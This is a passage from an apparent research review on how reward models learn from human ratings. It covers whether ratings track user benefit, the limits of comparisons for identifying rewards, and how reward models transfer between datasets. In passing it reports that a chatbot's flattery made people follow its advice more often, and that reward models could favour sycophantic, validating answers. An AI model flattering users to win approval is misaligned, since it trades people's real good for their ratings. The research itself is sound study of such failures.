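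The tutor version gave hints instead of full solutions and drew on teachers' notes about common mistakes. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the exam penalty, but it did not raise exam scores above those of students with no chatbot. In this setting, then, a chatbot could help students with the task without doing much harm to their learning. Someone choosing by practice scores alone would have been right to pick the tutor over the ordinary chatbot, but would also have picked the ordinary chatbot over no chatbot, even though it lowered exam scores.

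### Advice that people follow

The results for personal advice are less dramatic. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report on their well-being and what they had done.

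Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 76% said they had followed the advice. The hobby conversations also contained suggestions, and 60% of that group had followed theirs. If acting on advice is a sign of valuing it, people valued this advice a good deal. But at follow-up, the two groups did not differ on a combined score from questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being.

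The trial mainly measures outcomes, but its follow-up survey also collected a hindsight rating, which people give after seeing what came of an answer. The survey asked participants whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, and the two groups gave similar replies. So neither the hindsight rating nor the well-being score showed an advantage for advice on personal problems over a chat about hobbies.

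A smaller comparison within the trial supports the same conclusion. Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that had information about their circumstances. (Personalising advice in this way does not require a personalised reward model.) At follow-up, they had slightly higher well-being than people who received advice without this information. Those who followed the advice also rated its effect on them slightly more highly, so hindsight ratings rose along with well-being.

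Ratings made right after the conversation would have been harder to interpret. At that point, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about their hobbies, but the difference was gone at follow-up. Talking about a problem can be unpleasant without being harmful, so mood measured only then would have made the advice look worse than it turned out to be. Participants did rate the advice immediately, but Luettgau and colleagues used those ratings to predict who would follow it, not who would be better off. People's stated intention to follow the advice predicted this well, and their ratings of its value and safety did not detectably improve the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more.

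These results don't show that the advice was useless. General well-being is hard to change with one 20-minute conversation, and the benefit of a career decision may take longer than three weeks to appear. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both conversations helped a little or neither did. People who followed their advice reported better well-being than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Following suggestions may help, or people who are ready to make changes may be improving anyway.

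### Costs that belong to no single answer

In each of these cases, a careful rater could in principle have noticed a problem in the answer. Some harms may not be visible in any one answer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and used a browser extension to block the websites. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not for company.

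Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more among participants who stopped using AI for two weeks. They also reported more in-person contact and social support, with no significant change in how long they worked. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI.

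Zhao and colleagues measured only outcomes and collected no ratings of answers, but the likely explanation for their findings suggests that ratings can miss a loss to the user. A recipe from ChatGPT may be excellent, and its user may be right to give it full marks, even if asking ChatGPT replaced a phone call to a parent. Missing one call would mean little on its own. A rater comparing two recipes would see no sign of this loss, and a hindsight rating given after dinner would miss it too. It only appears when one compares weeks with an assistant to weeks without one.

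The effect was small, and neither emotional state nor general psychological well-being changed significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, which can influence how people describe their loneliness. They had also all agreed to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, so the study may be missing people who depend more on AI assistants. And 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this difference, but the adjustment could only use what they knew about the people who left.

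A smaller experiment also suggests that an assistant is a weak substitute for company. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which 296 first-year university students texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This study, too, measured outcomes but did not compare them with ratings of the chatbot's answers.

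Using people's behaviour as a kind of rating assumes that they come back to what is good for them, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with nearly 1,000 people. The trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the type of conversation or of using voice instead of text. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence.

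Heavy use of an AI assistant may have harmed people, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more among people who used it for longer each day, which fits the second explanation better. However, giving it up did help people who had had an account for longer. Either way, how much people use an assistant is poor evidence that it benefits them.

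### Which requests show the widest gap

Ratings should follow benefit most closely when the benefit comes from the task's result and the person can check that result. Someone who asks for help with a broken spreadsheet formula soon finds out whether the new one works, and may not want to learn to write formulas. None of these experiments tested such a request, so this expectation rests on reasoning. It fails if the person would have benefited from solving the problem themselves or asking a colleague.

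No study has used the same method to compare the gap between ratings and benefit across several kinds of request. On current evidence, the gap seems widest when people ask for a judgement of their own conduct. In an experiment on such requests, ratings rose while a plausible sign of benefit fell in the same people. The user gives the only account of the dispute, would like to hear that they were right, and may benefit most from hearing that they were wrong. People's preferences in an adviser may add to the problem. When Kumar and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates which chatbot they would choose for advice on a personal problem, most preferred a friendly companion or an ordinary assistant to one that acted as a coach.

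Requests for help with learning come next, because learners often need to do the work that a complete answer saves them. There is strong evidence on how such answers affect learning, but only indirect evidence on how learners rate them. For general personal advice, the UK trial found no conflict between hindsight ratings and well-being, but the advice influenced people a lot and brought little measurable gain. For everyday tasks, the loss from any one answer is probably tiny and matters only because people ask so often.

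The requests with the widest gap are also uncommon. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, compared with about 24% each for writing and seeking information. If a developer collected ratings in those proportions, the ratings could match what is good for people well on average, but a reward model trained on them could still favour the wrong answer when someone asks whether they should apologise.

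## What can comparisons between answers tell a reward model?

Even if every rater reliably chose the answer that was better for the person, a reward model trained on those choices would not learn how much good either answer did. For example, if someone asks whether to apologise to their sister, both answers may leave them worse off, but the rater still has to pick one. Collecting more comparisons supplies some of the information missing from a single comparison, but not all of it, however many a developer collects.

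### Comparing one conversation with another

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and raters almost always compare answers to the same prompt. Any amount that depends only on the prompt is part of both scores, so it cancels:

$$[r(x, y_A) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_B) + c(x)] = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$$

The amount $c(x)$ can be different for every prompt, so comparisons leave far more undecided than a single zero point shared by all prompts. Suppose one person asks for a soup recipe and another asks whether to apologise. One reward model scores two recipes 2 and 1, and two replies about the apology 1 and 0. Another gives the recipes the same scores but the replies about the apology 11 and 10. Both models predict that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scored answer in each pair, so no number of these comparisons could distinguish the models. Yet if we read the scores as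 benefit, the best recipe did more good than the best advice according to the first model, and much less according to the second.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves the general result and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when several fit the data equally well, even with infinite data, and add that this is often harmless. A developer who only wants the best of several answers to one prompt can ignore $c(x)$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an offset shared by all the answers doesn't affect which one wins. But an error that varies between answers can change which one the developer picks.

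The offsets matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to find the conversations that served people worst. A reward model scores every conversation with the same network, but the differences in scores between prompts come from that network's design and training, not from raters' choices. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt, so a score that puts an answer near the top for one prompt may be middling for another.

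The absolute level of a reward model's scores matters if a developer adds them up over a conversation. Suppose each of an assistant's replies scores −0.2. Five more turns then lower the total by 1 point, and a policy trained on the total would learn to finish quickly. If the developer adds 1 to every score, the same five turns raise the total by 4 points, and the policy would learn to keep the person talking. The raters' comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, reports this problem in its experiments. In its simplest illustration, a player loses 1 point for every step on the way to a goal. If the player gains a point for each step instead, the best strategy is never to reach the goal.

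Developers of chat assistants usually avoid summing scores across a conversation by treating each reply as a separate task. The offsets then do no harm, but the scores don't show whether the conversation should have continued. A rater may prefer a reply that ends the conversation to one that asks another question, but this only compares the two replies and doesn't show whether the whole exchange was worth having.

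Comparing answers to different prompts could fix this, but more comparisons of the same kind, or a better question about the same two answers, can't. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason why both answers must share a prompt. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies, raters would label cross-prompt pairs more accurately, because the differences in quality are larger on average. In their worked example, a rater who picks the better answer 67% of the time would do so 78% of the time if the variance in quality were four times as large. The comparisons have to connect different kinds of request, though. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

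The proof assumes that raters judge all answers on one scale. Geach's point about "good" makes this doubtful for task ratings of answers as different as a soup recipe and advice about a quarrel. But someone who had both conversations could sensibly answer "Which of these conversations did you more good?" They could also answer "Would you rather have had this conversation or not?", which would supply a zero point as well. Skalse and colleagues recover a reward function most completely from comparisons flexible enough to include a single step against no step.

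Another option is to collect labels other than comparisons. HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4, but a 4 for correctness on a recipe may not reflect the same benefit as a 4 on a reply about an apology. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill (2025) collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for an answer. He proves that no method using only choices can reliably find the model people would most prefer, because choices don't show whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. Training that included the payment judgements beat training on choices alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Payment judgements put different requests on one scale, but richer people can pay more for the same benefit, and the amounts leave out benefits people don't foresee.

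### Whether raters judge outcomes or choices

Adding up scores turn by turn also assumes that a rater's judgement of a reply covers only that turn. Most methods make this assumption by supposing that people compare the rewards earned within the two stretches of behaviour they see, called the partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far each stretch falls short of the best decisions available. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, because most tickets lose. A rater comparing partial returns would rank the winner above someone who kept their money, but a rater judging by regret would rank the winner lower.

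To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses a point or two per move. People then chose between pairs of short drives. On 1,812 choices from 50 people, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted people well.

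Because the game had no element of chance, low regret just meant earning points and ending in a good position. The experiment therefore shows that people consider where the van ends up after a drive, but it doesn't show whether they would forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

When raters compare answers, their choices may already include a guess about what happens next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the usual training of chat models makes more sense if they do. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn then takes the future into account as far as the raters did. But adding up these scores as if they were ordinary rewards often introduces an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging the task.

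Raters can judge whether advice was good for a person by its outcome or by the quality of the decision, and each method has a weakness. Suppose an assistant tells someone to have a mole checked, and the mole is harmless. A label based on the outcome would count against the advice, because the person wasted an afternoon. Over many people, outcome labels would still favour the advice because a few of the moles are dangerous, so more data helps. A label based on the quality of the decision doesn't require this averaging, but the rater has to know what good medical advice is.

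Decision labels may also carry over badly to new circumstances. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on what an action leads to, such data can leave the reward completely undetermined wherever actions have different consequences from those in training. If raters approve of seeing a doctor where care is free, we can't tell from their approval whether a diagnosis is worth a month's wages where care costs that much.

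Developers can try to influence which kind of judgement people make. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed only the question in the delivery game, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version with chance, a question meant to make people weigh expected outcomes moved them significantly towards judging decisions instead. Teaching people to calculate the intended quantity worked much better, although people who had learned to calculate regret in one game didn't use it noticeably more in another.

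A better question therefore helps a little, but training helps more, at least in small games with known points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of label. Outcome labels show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while decision labels show that buying a ticket is unwise. Together they reveal more about what the person values than either does alone.

### Labels that answer different questions

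Raters in one dataset may be answering different questions without anyone recording it, as Anthropic's crowdworkers may have done. Suppose 60% of labels judge how well an answer does the task, and these favour answer X with probability 0.9. The other 40% judge the person's good and favour answer Y with probability 0.8, so they favour X with probability 0.2. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of label learns the pooled probability:

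$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

This corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.49, in favour of X. The model would have put X ahead by 2.20 if trained only on the task labels, and Y ahead by 1.39 if trained only on the others. The pooled model's mild preference for X matches neither group's view. It also depends on the mix of labels. Even if everyone's opinion of both answers stayed the same, Y would come out ahead if the share of task labels fell below 43%.

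*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, including who the rater is, how they understood the question, and any passing lapse of judgement. Its main theorem shows that a flexible enough reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, if it has unlimited data and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of votes it gets against the others.

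Suppose the student from earlier asks for a history essay, and raters compare three answers, which are a finished essay, a detailed outline and a bare list of questions. The 60% of raters who judge how well each answer does the task rank them in that order. The 40% who judge what is good for the student put the outline first, the questions second and the essay last. On average, the essay wins 60% of its comparisons, the outline 70% and the questions 20%. The outline therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the essay. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these labels gives the following predictions.

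| Comparison | Labels favouring the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Essay or outline | 60% | 42% |
| Essay or questions | 60% | 78% |
| Outline or questions | 100% | 82% |

No rater puts the list of questions first, but if the developer had left it out, the essay would have beaten the outline by 60 to 40. So an answer's score can depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample, as well as on the mix of raters.

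A Borda count also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and value an answer at 4 points with the grant information and 5 without it. The rest value it at 10 with the information and 0 without. Including the information gives an average of 5.2 points, against 4.0 for leaving it out, but 80% of labels favour leaving it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average to the average that training achieves, which is 1.3 here.

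Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average benefit. But they also prove that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Giving extra weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

They tested the effect of pooling on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 52% of the prompts. This fell to 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both sets. They then trained models to output a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where labels conflict, and judged each answer by the low end of its range.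 The best version preferred the harmful reply for 13% of prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary pooled model. This method can detect disagreement that nobody recorded, but it can't identify which of the conflicting labels were about the person's good.

Asking a better question removes this limit to the extent that it gets every rater to judge the same thing. The developer can also record which question each label answers, train separate models, and decide openly how to weigh them. Neither approach would settle the Pell Grant case, where people answer the same question but have different preferences. For that, the developer needs to know who the rater is or how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strong their preference is, and shows that,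 under its model of how people decide, this can recover the average preference of a varied group. The tests used simulated data and choices between rewards at different times, not ratings of chat answers.

A single rater can also be conflicted, thinking the essay is the better answer but worrying about the exam, and still have to choose one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) observes that a forced choice looks the same in the data whether the rater was sure or torn. An "I can't decide" button would preserve some of this difference, as would asking the two questions separately. If raters have no real preference to begin with, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues is sometimes the case, averaging their choices cannot recover one.

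### How far a perfect judge of the task could go

Suppose that all these problems are solved, and a reward model ranks answers perfectly by task quality. How often it also ranks them correctly by overall good depends on how closely task quality and overall good are related. A simple estimate assumes that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, meaning that both follow bell curves and are linearly related.

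Take two answers at random. Let $D_T$ be the difference in their task quality and $D_G$ the difference in overall good, both scaled to have a variance of 1. Then

$$D_G = \rho D_T + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, N$$

where $N$ is everything about the person's good that task quality doesn't predict. The model is right when $D_T$ and $D_G$ have the same sign. If we plot $D_T$ against $N$, every direction from the centre is equally likely, and the signs differ in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos \rho$. At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60°, so the model is wrong 120/360, or a third, of the time. In general,

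$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This gives about 67% at ρ = 0.5 and 80% at ρ = 0.8. To reach 90%, ρ would have to be about 0.95. Dunlap (1994) introduced this way of turning a correlation into a probability in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) recommend it as easier for a broad audience to interpret.

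Real reward models also make mistakes in judging task quality. Suppose one orders 75% of pairs correctly by task quality, and its errors are unrelated to the person's good. Under the same assumptions, its scores correlate at 0.71 with task quality. If ρ is 0.8, their correlation with overall good is 0.71 × 0.8, or 0.57, and the model orders 69% of pairs correctly by overall good. More task ratings could raise that figure towards 80% but not beyond it.

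The experiments on advice, learning and sycophancy don't provide a value of ρ, and a single value would hide differences between kinds of request. Suppose ρ is 0.8 for 95% of requests and −0.5 for the other 5%, such as questions about whether the user was in the right. Overall accuracy is then 77%, but on that 5% the model is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The correlation may also come from differences between prompts. If easy requests tend to get answers that are both competent and useful, task quality and benefit will correlate across a whole dataset. But they may barely correlate among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers the reward model has to compare. The formula should therefore use the correlation within prompts, which could be much lower. The formula also counts every mistake equally, so choosing a slightly worse recipe weighs as much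 as choosing advice that ends a friendship. Finally, it describes random pairs, while training favours the highest-scoring answers, for which the relation between task quality and benefit may differ.

Asking raters about something more closely related to the person's good could raise the ceiling, provided they can judge it. Labels based on what happened to people afterwards could raise it further. Either way, the reward model would no longer depend on task quality alone. The text of an answer may contain other signs of benefit, such as whether it flatters the user or leaves them something to work out, but a model can learn to use these only if its labels reflect them.

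## Do reward models carry over from one task to another?

Developers train a reward model on ratings from a limited set of tasks, then use it to score answers to almost anything a user might ask. Researchers can test how well this works without settling what is good for people. For example, they can train a reward model on helpfulness judgements from one collection of requests and test it on helpfulness judgements from another. The kind of rating stays roughly the same while the task, dataset, language or difficulty changes. If reward models did badly on these tests, there would be little reason to trust them on the harder problem of generalising from task ratings to a person's overall good.

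An encouraging early result came from *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with people's choices between the news summaries almost as often as those people agreed with one another. But the shift was mild, since the task was still to summarise a text and the same labellers judged both sets.

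A less encouraging result came from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model can outperform the small one if it already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining.

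Success was measured as the share of the accuracy gap that the student recovered between its small teacher model and a large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 74.0% accurate, the student 75.7% and the large model with correct labels 79.3%, the student has recovered 1.7 of 5.3 points, or 32%. Students recovered a large share of the gap on many language tasks, but usually only about a tenth on OpenAI's own data for training reward models.

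### Moving between datasets

Burns and colleagues mostly tested students on the kind of data the teacher had labelled. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also tested across datasets. They used three collections of helpfulness judgements and three of harmlessness judgements, trained reward models on one collection, and tested them on all three in the same category.

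The helpfulness collections were Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 (a successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer) and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. The harmlessness collections were Anthropic's harmlessness data; PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer answers with less safe ones; and RAIL, which rates answers on several criteria for responsible AI. So the kind of rating is only roughly the same within each category. The texts also differ in length, with preferred answers averaging 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 but only 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

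Le and colleagues ran every experiment with two families of models, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to teach another with 8 billion. They split each training set in half, trained the teacher on one half with the dataset's own labels, then used it to label the other half for the student. They did not train any model on data from the target collections.

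The first two measures are how far the student beats its teacher on the source dataset and on each target. The third, the net transfer score, is the gain on the target minus any loss on the source. Subtracting the loss matters for SEAM, in which the large model writes out principles and reasons before the small model picks the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 10.0 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but fell 15.7 points behind it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.7.

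The main comparison is with the "strong ceiling", an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the test dataset's own labels. With the simplest training method, students fell short of it by 1.0 point on their source dataset and by 6.4 points on the others, so testing only on held-out pairs from the source dataset would have missed most of the shortfall.

The students had two disadvantages on a new dataset: their labels came from a weak teacher, and those labels came from the wrong dataset. Le and colleagues separate the two by adding a large model trained on the source dataset's own labels. If $A$ is accuracy on the target, the shortfall is

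$$A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{student}} = (A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{source}}) + (A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{student}})$$

where $A_{\text{source}}$ belongs to this extra model. On average, 6.4 = 5.2 + 1.2. More than four fifths of the shortfall would have remained with perfectly good labels from the source dataset.

The average of 5.2 points hides a large difference between the categories. It comes to about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Averaged over the two model families, the large models trained on each helpfulness dataset's own labels had these accuracies:

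| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 59.7% | 72.7% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.6% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.5% | 63.8% | 77.4% |

Reward models transfer worst between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data, losing more than 12 points in each direction. This could be because the answers in the two datasets differ most in length, or because Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

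On harmlessness, models trained on RAIL predicted 95.9% of the choices in PKU-SafeRLHF, while models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself predicted only 88.7%, so training on the target dataset doesn't always give the highest accuracy. On the other two datasets, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF were 8 to 10 points less accurate than models trained on those datasets. The RAIL models were right about only 69.9% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, but models trained on those pairs did little better, at 72.6%. A low score on a new dataset can mean that its pairs are hard to predict, so accuracy there is a poor measure of transfer unless it is compared with that of a model trained on the new dataset.

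The harmlessness datasets may also share a shortcut. In all three, the longer answer is preferred in only 34% to 43% of pairs, so a model that had learned only to favour short answers would beat guessing on each.

### Keeping what the model already knew

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset was damaging general knowledge in the large model, and designed a remedy they call representation anchoring. As a language model reads an answer, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the reward model computes its score from these. Anchoring keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model alongside the one in training and penalises the distance between their representations:

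$$\text{loss} = \text{preference loss} + \lambda \times \text{mean of } (h - h_0)^2$$

$h$ is the reward model's final-layer activations, $h_0$ is those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mean covers the tokens of both answers in a pair. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training, so the finished reward model takes no extra compute to run.

Anchored students matched the ceiling on their source datasets, and their average shortfall on new datasets was 5.5 points, down from 6.4 without anchoring. Almost all of the improvement came from reducing the part of the shortfall due to weak labels, which fell from 1.2 points to 0.2. All the anchored students learned from a weak teacher's labels, so it is unclear whether anchoring would also help a model trained on the source dataset's own labels.

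The researchers tested whether other ways of limiting how much the model changes in training would work as well as anchoring. Stopping early helped somewhat, as did giving the model fewer parameters to adjust. Keeping its parameters near their original values worked slightly better than anchoring for a Llama student moving from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback, but much worse for the move to Anthropic's data. A heavier anchoring penalty also did worse, since the model has to change somewhat to learn the ratings.

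Better accuracy on pairs also led to better selection among four answers. When Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers, the anchored model was right 48.9% of the time and the plain one 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. An anchored model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 55.5%.

Anchoring failed for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. It scored 56.8%, below its much smaller teacher at 59.4%, and none of the penalty strengths or layers the researchers tried fixed this. The large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4%, so the weak labels weren't the main problem. SEAM, which relies on principles the large model already had, scored 67.6% on the same test, but it scored 11.6 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3. The pretrained model seems to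 have contained useful information about Anthropic's comparisons, and learning HelpSteer3's standard well seems to have interfered with using it.

### Other languages, messier text and harder tasks

When the datasets differ in everything at once, it is hard to tell which difference hurts performance. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, changed less at a time. They used questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, where readers' votes had decided which answer counted as better. They trained reward models on the English text and tested them on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. On average, these models scored about 4 points lower than models trained on the translations. In another test, they trained on versions that a language model had rewritten in formal English and tested on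 the original posts, which included slang and spelling mistakes. The drop was about 6 points.

The small loss across languages fits earlier work cited by Wu and Choudhury. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that reward models trained in one language transfer well to others. But a translated test keeps the preferences of the original English-speaking voters, so it shows whether a reward model can recognise the same answer in Korean, not whether Korean readers would have voted the same way.

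DIAL, the paper's own method, needs unlabelled text from the target. It adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which is trained to distinguish source texts from target texts by their internal representations. The rest of the model is trained to prevent this while still predicting the source labels. If English and Korean answers end up with similar representations, whatever separates good from bad English answers should also separate good from bad Korean ones.

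A theorem supports the idea. If $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the reward model's error on the source and the target, then

$$\epsilon_T \leq \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

where $W_1$ measures how far one would have to move the source texts, on average, to make them match the target texts, and $K$ limits how steeply the reward can change from one text to a nearby one. DIAL tries to shrink both terms. The theorem assumes, however, that one true standard applies to both sets of texts. If people want something different from an answer in the target, making the texts look alike inside the model does nothing to reveal it.

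DIAL removed all of the transfer loss across languages and about half on messy text. Its designers also describe a way it can fail. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out, and the source always has one vegetable among fruits, while the target always has one fruit among vegetables. The model could represent the two sets of texts similarly and still learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, which is always right in the source but always wrong in the target.

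Moving from short texts to long ones was much harder. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on scores for fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, of roughly 10 to 100 words, then used it to score whole essays of 200 to 600 words. Its ranking of the essays correlated with the human scores at 0.51, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on whole essays. DIAL raised the correlation only to 0.56, and an older method that maintains the model's ability to write text did equally well.

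Easy-to-hard transfer has gone better in mathematics. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy problems and tested them on hard ones. Reward models carried over better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which suggests that learning to judge an answer transfers more readily than learning to produce one. Transfer is probably harder for essays because easy and hard maths problems both require correct reasoning, whereas the parts of a good essay must also fit together, which scores for single fragments don't measure.

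### Explicit and implicit reward models

The design of a reward model also affects how well it carries over. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit reward models, which output a score, with implicit ones, which are part of a policy trained with direct preference optimisation. Using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, they trained both kinds on one dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and five others.

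Neither explicit nor implicit reward models had an advantage on the dataset they were trained on, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. The researchers suggest that an implicit reward depends on how well the policy can write good answers, which may be harder to learn than recognising them.

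They also repeated the test of transfer from Reddit posts to news, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The explicit reward model again did better than the implicit one. It was also more useful for training a policy. After two further rounds of training on new answers that the reward model had ranked, the policy won 13.9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with an implicit one.

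Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. With the 2-billion-parameter model, an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 74.4% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. That is about the same as the 74.1% for a model trained on Arena's own data, even though GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels. The Arena model, however, predicted only 66.2% of the choices in UltraFeedback, against 77.7% for a model trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is about fifteen times as large and draws its prompts from many sources, which probably helps. Both models did poorly on Anthropic's data, scoring 58.0% and 54.2%.

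Going from 2 to 7 billion parameters within the same model family raised average accuracy by about 3 points on the familiar dataset and 3.5 points on the others, but did not close the gap between them.

### Between checkable and open-ended tasks

The experiments so far measure the reward model's own accuracy, whereas Yin and colleagues tested the assistants that training produces. As described earlier, they found that training with a reward model on chat prompts improved mathematics about as much as training with an automatic checker did, but training with a checker produced much worse open-ended answers. Both methods also improved programming. On one coding test, the small model they started from scored 58.5%. Training with a reward model on chat prompts raised this to 82.3%, and training with a checker on mathematics raised it to 82.9%, although the mathematics prompts contained almost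 no programming. Training with a checker gave better results on a second coding test and on the hardest competition mathematics.

To find out what caused the difference in open-ended quality, the researchers kept the reward model the same and changed the prompts. The assistant won 34% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after training on mathematics prompts, 48% after training on questions from many academic subjects, 54% with an even mix of mathematics and chat, and 61% with chat alone. The mixed run was no worse at mathematics than the run on mathematics alone. More data did not make up for the checker's narrowness, since a model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts won only 30%.

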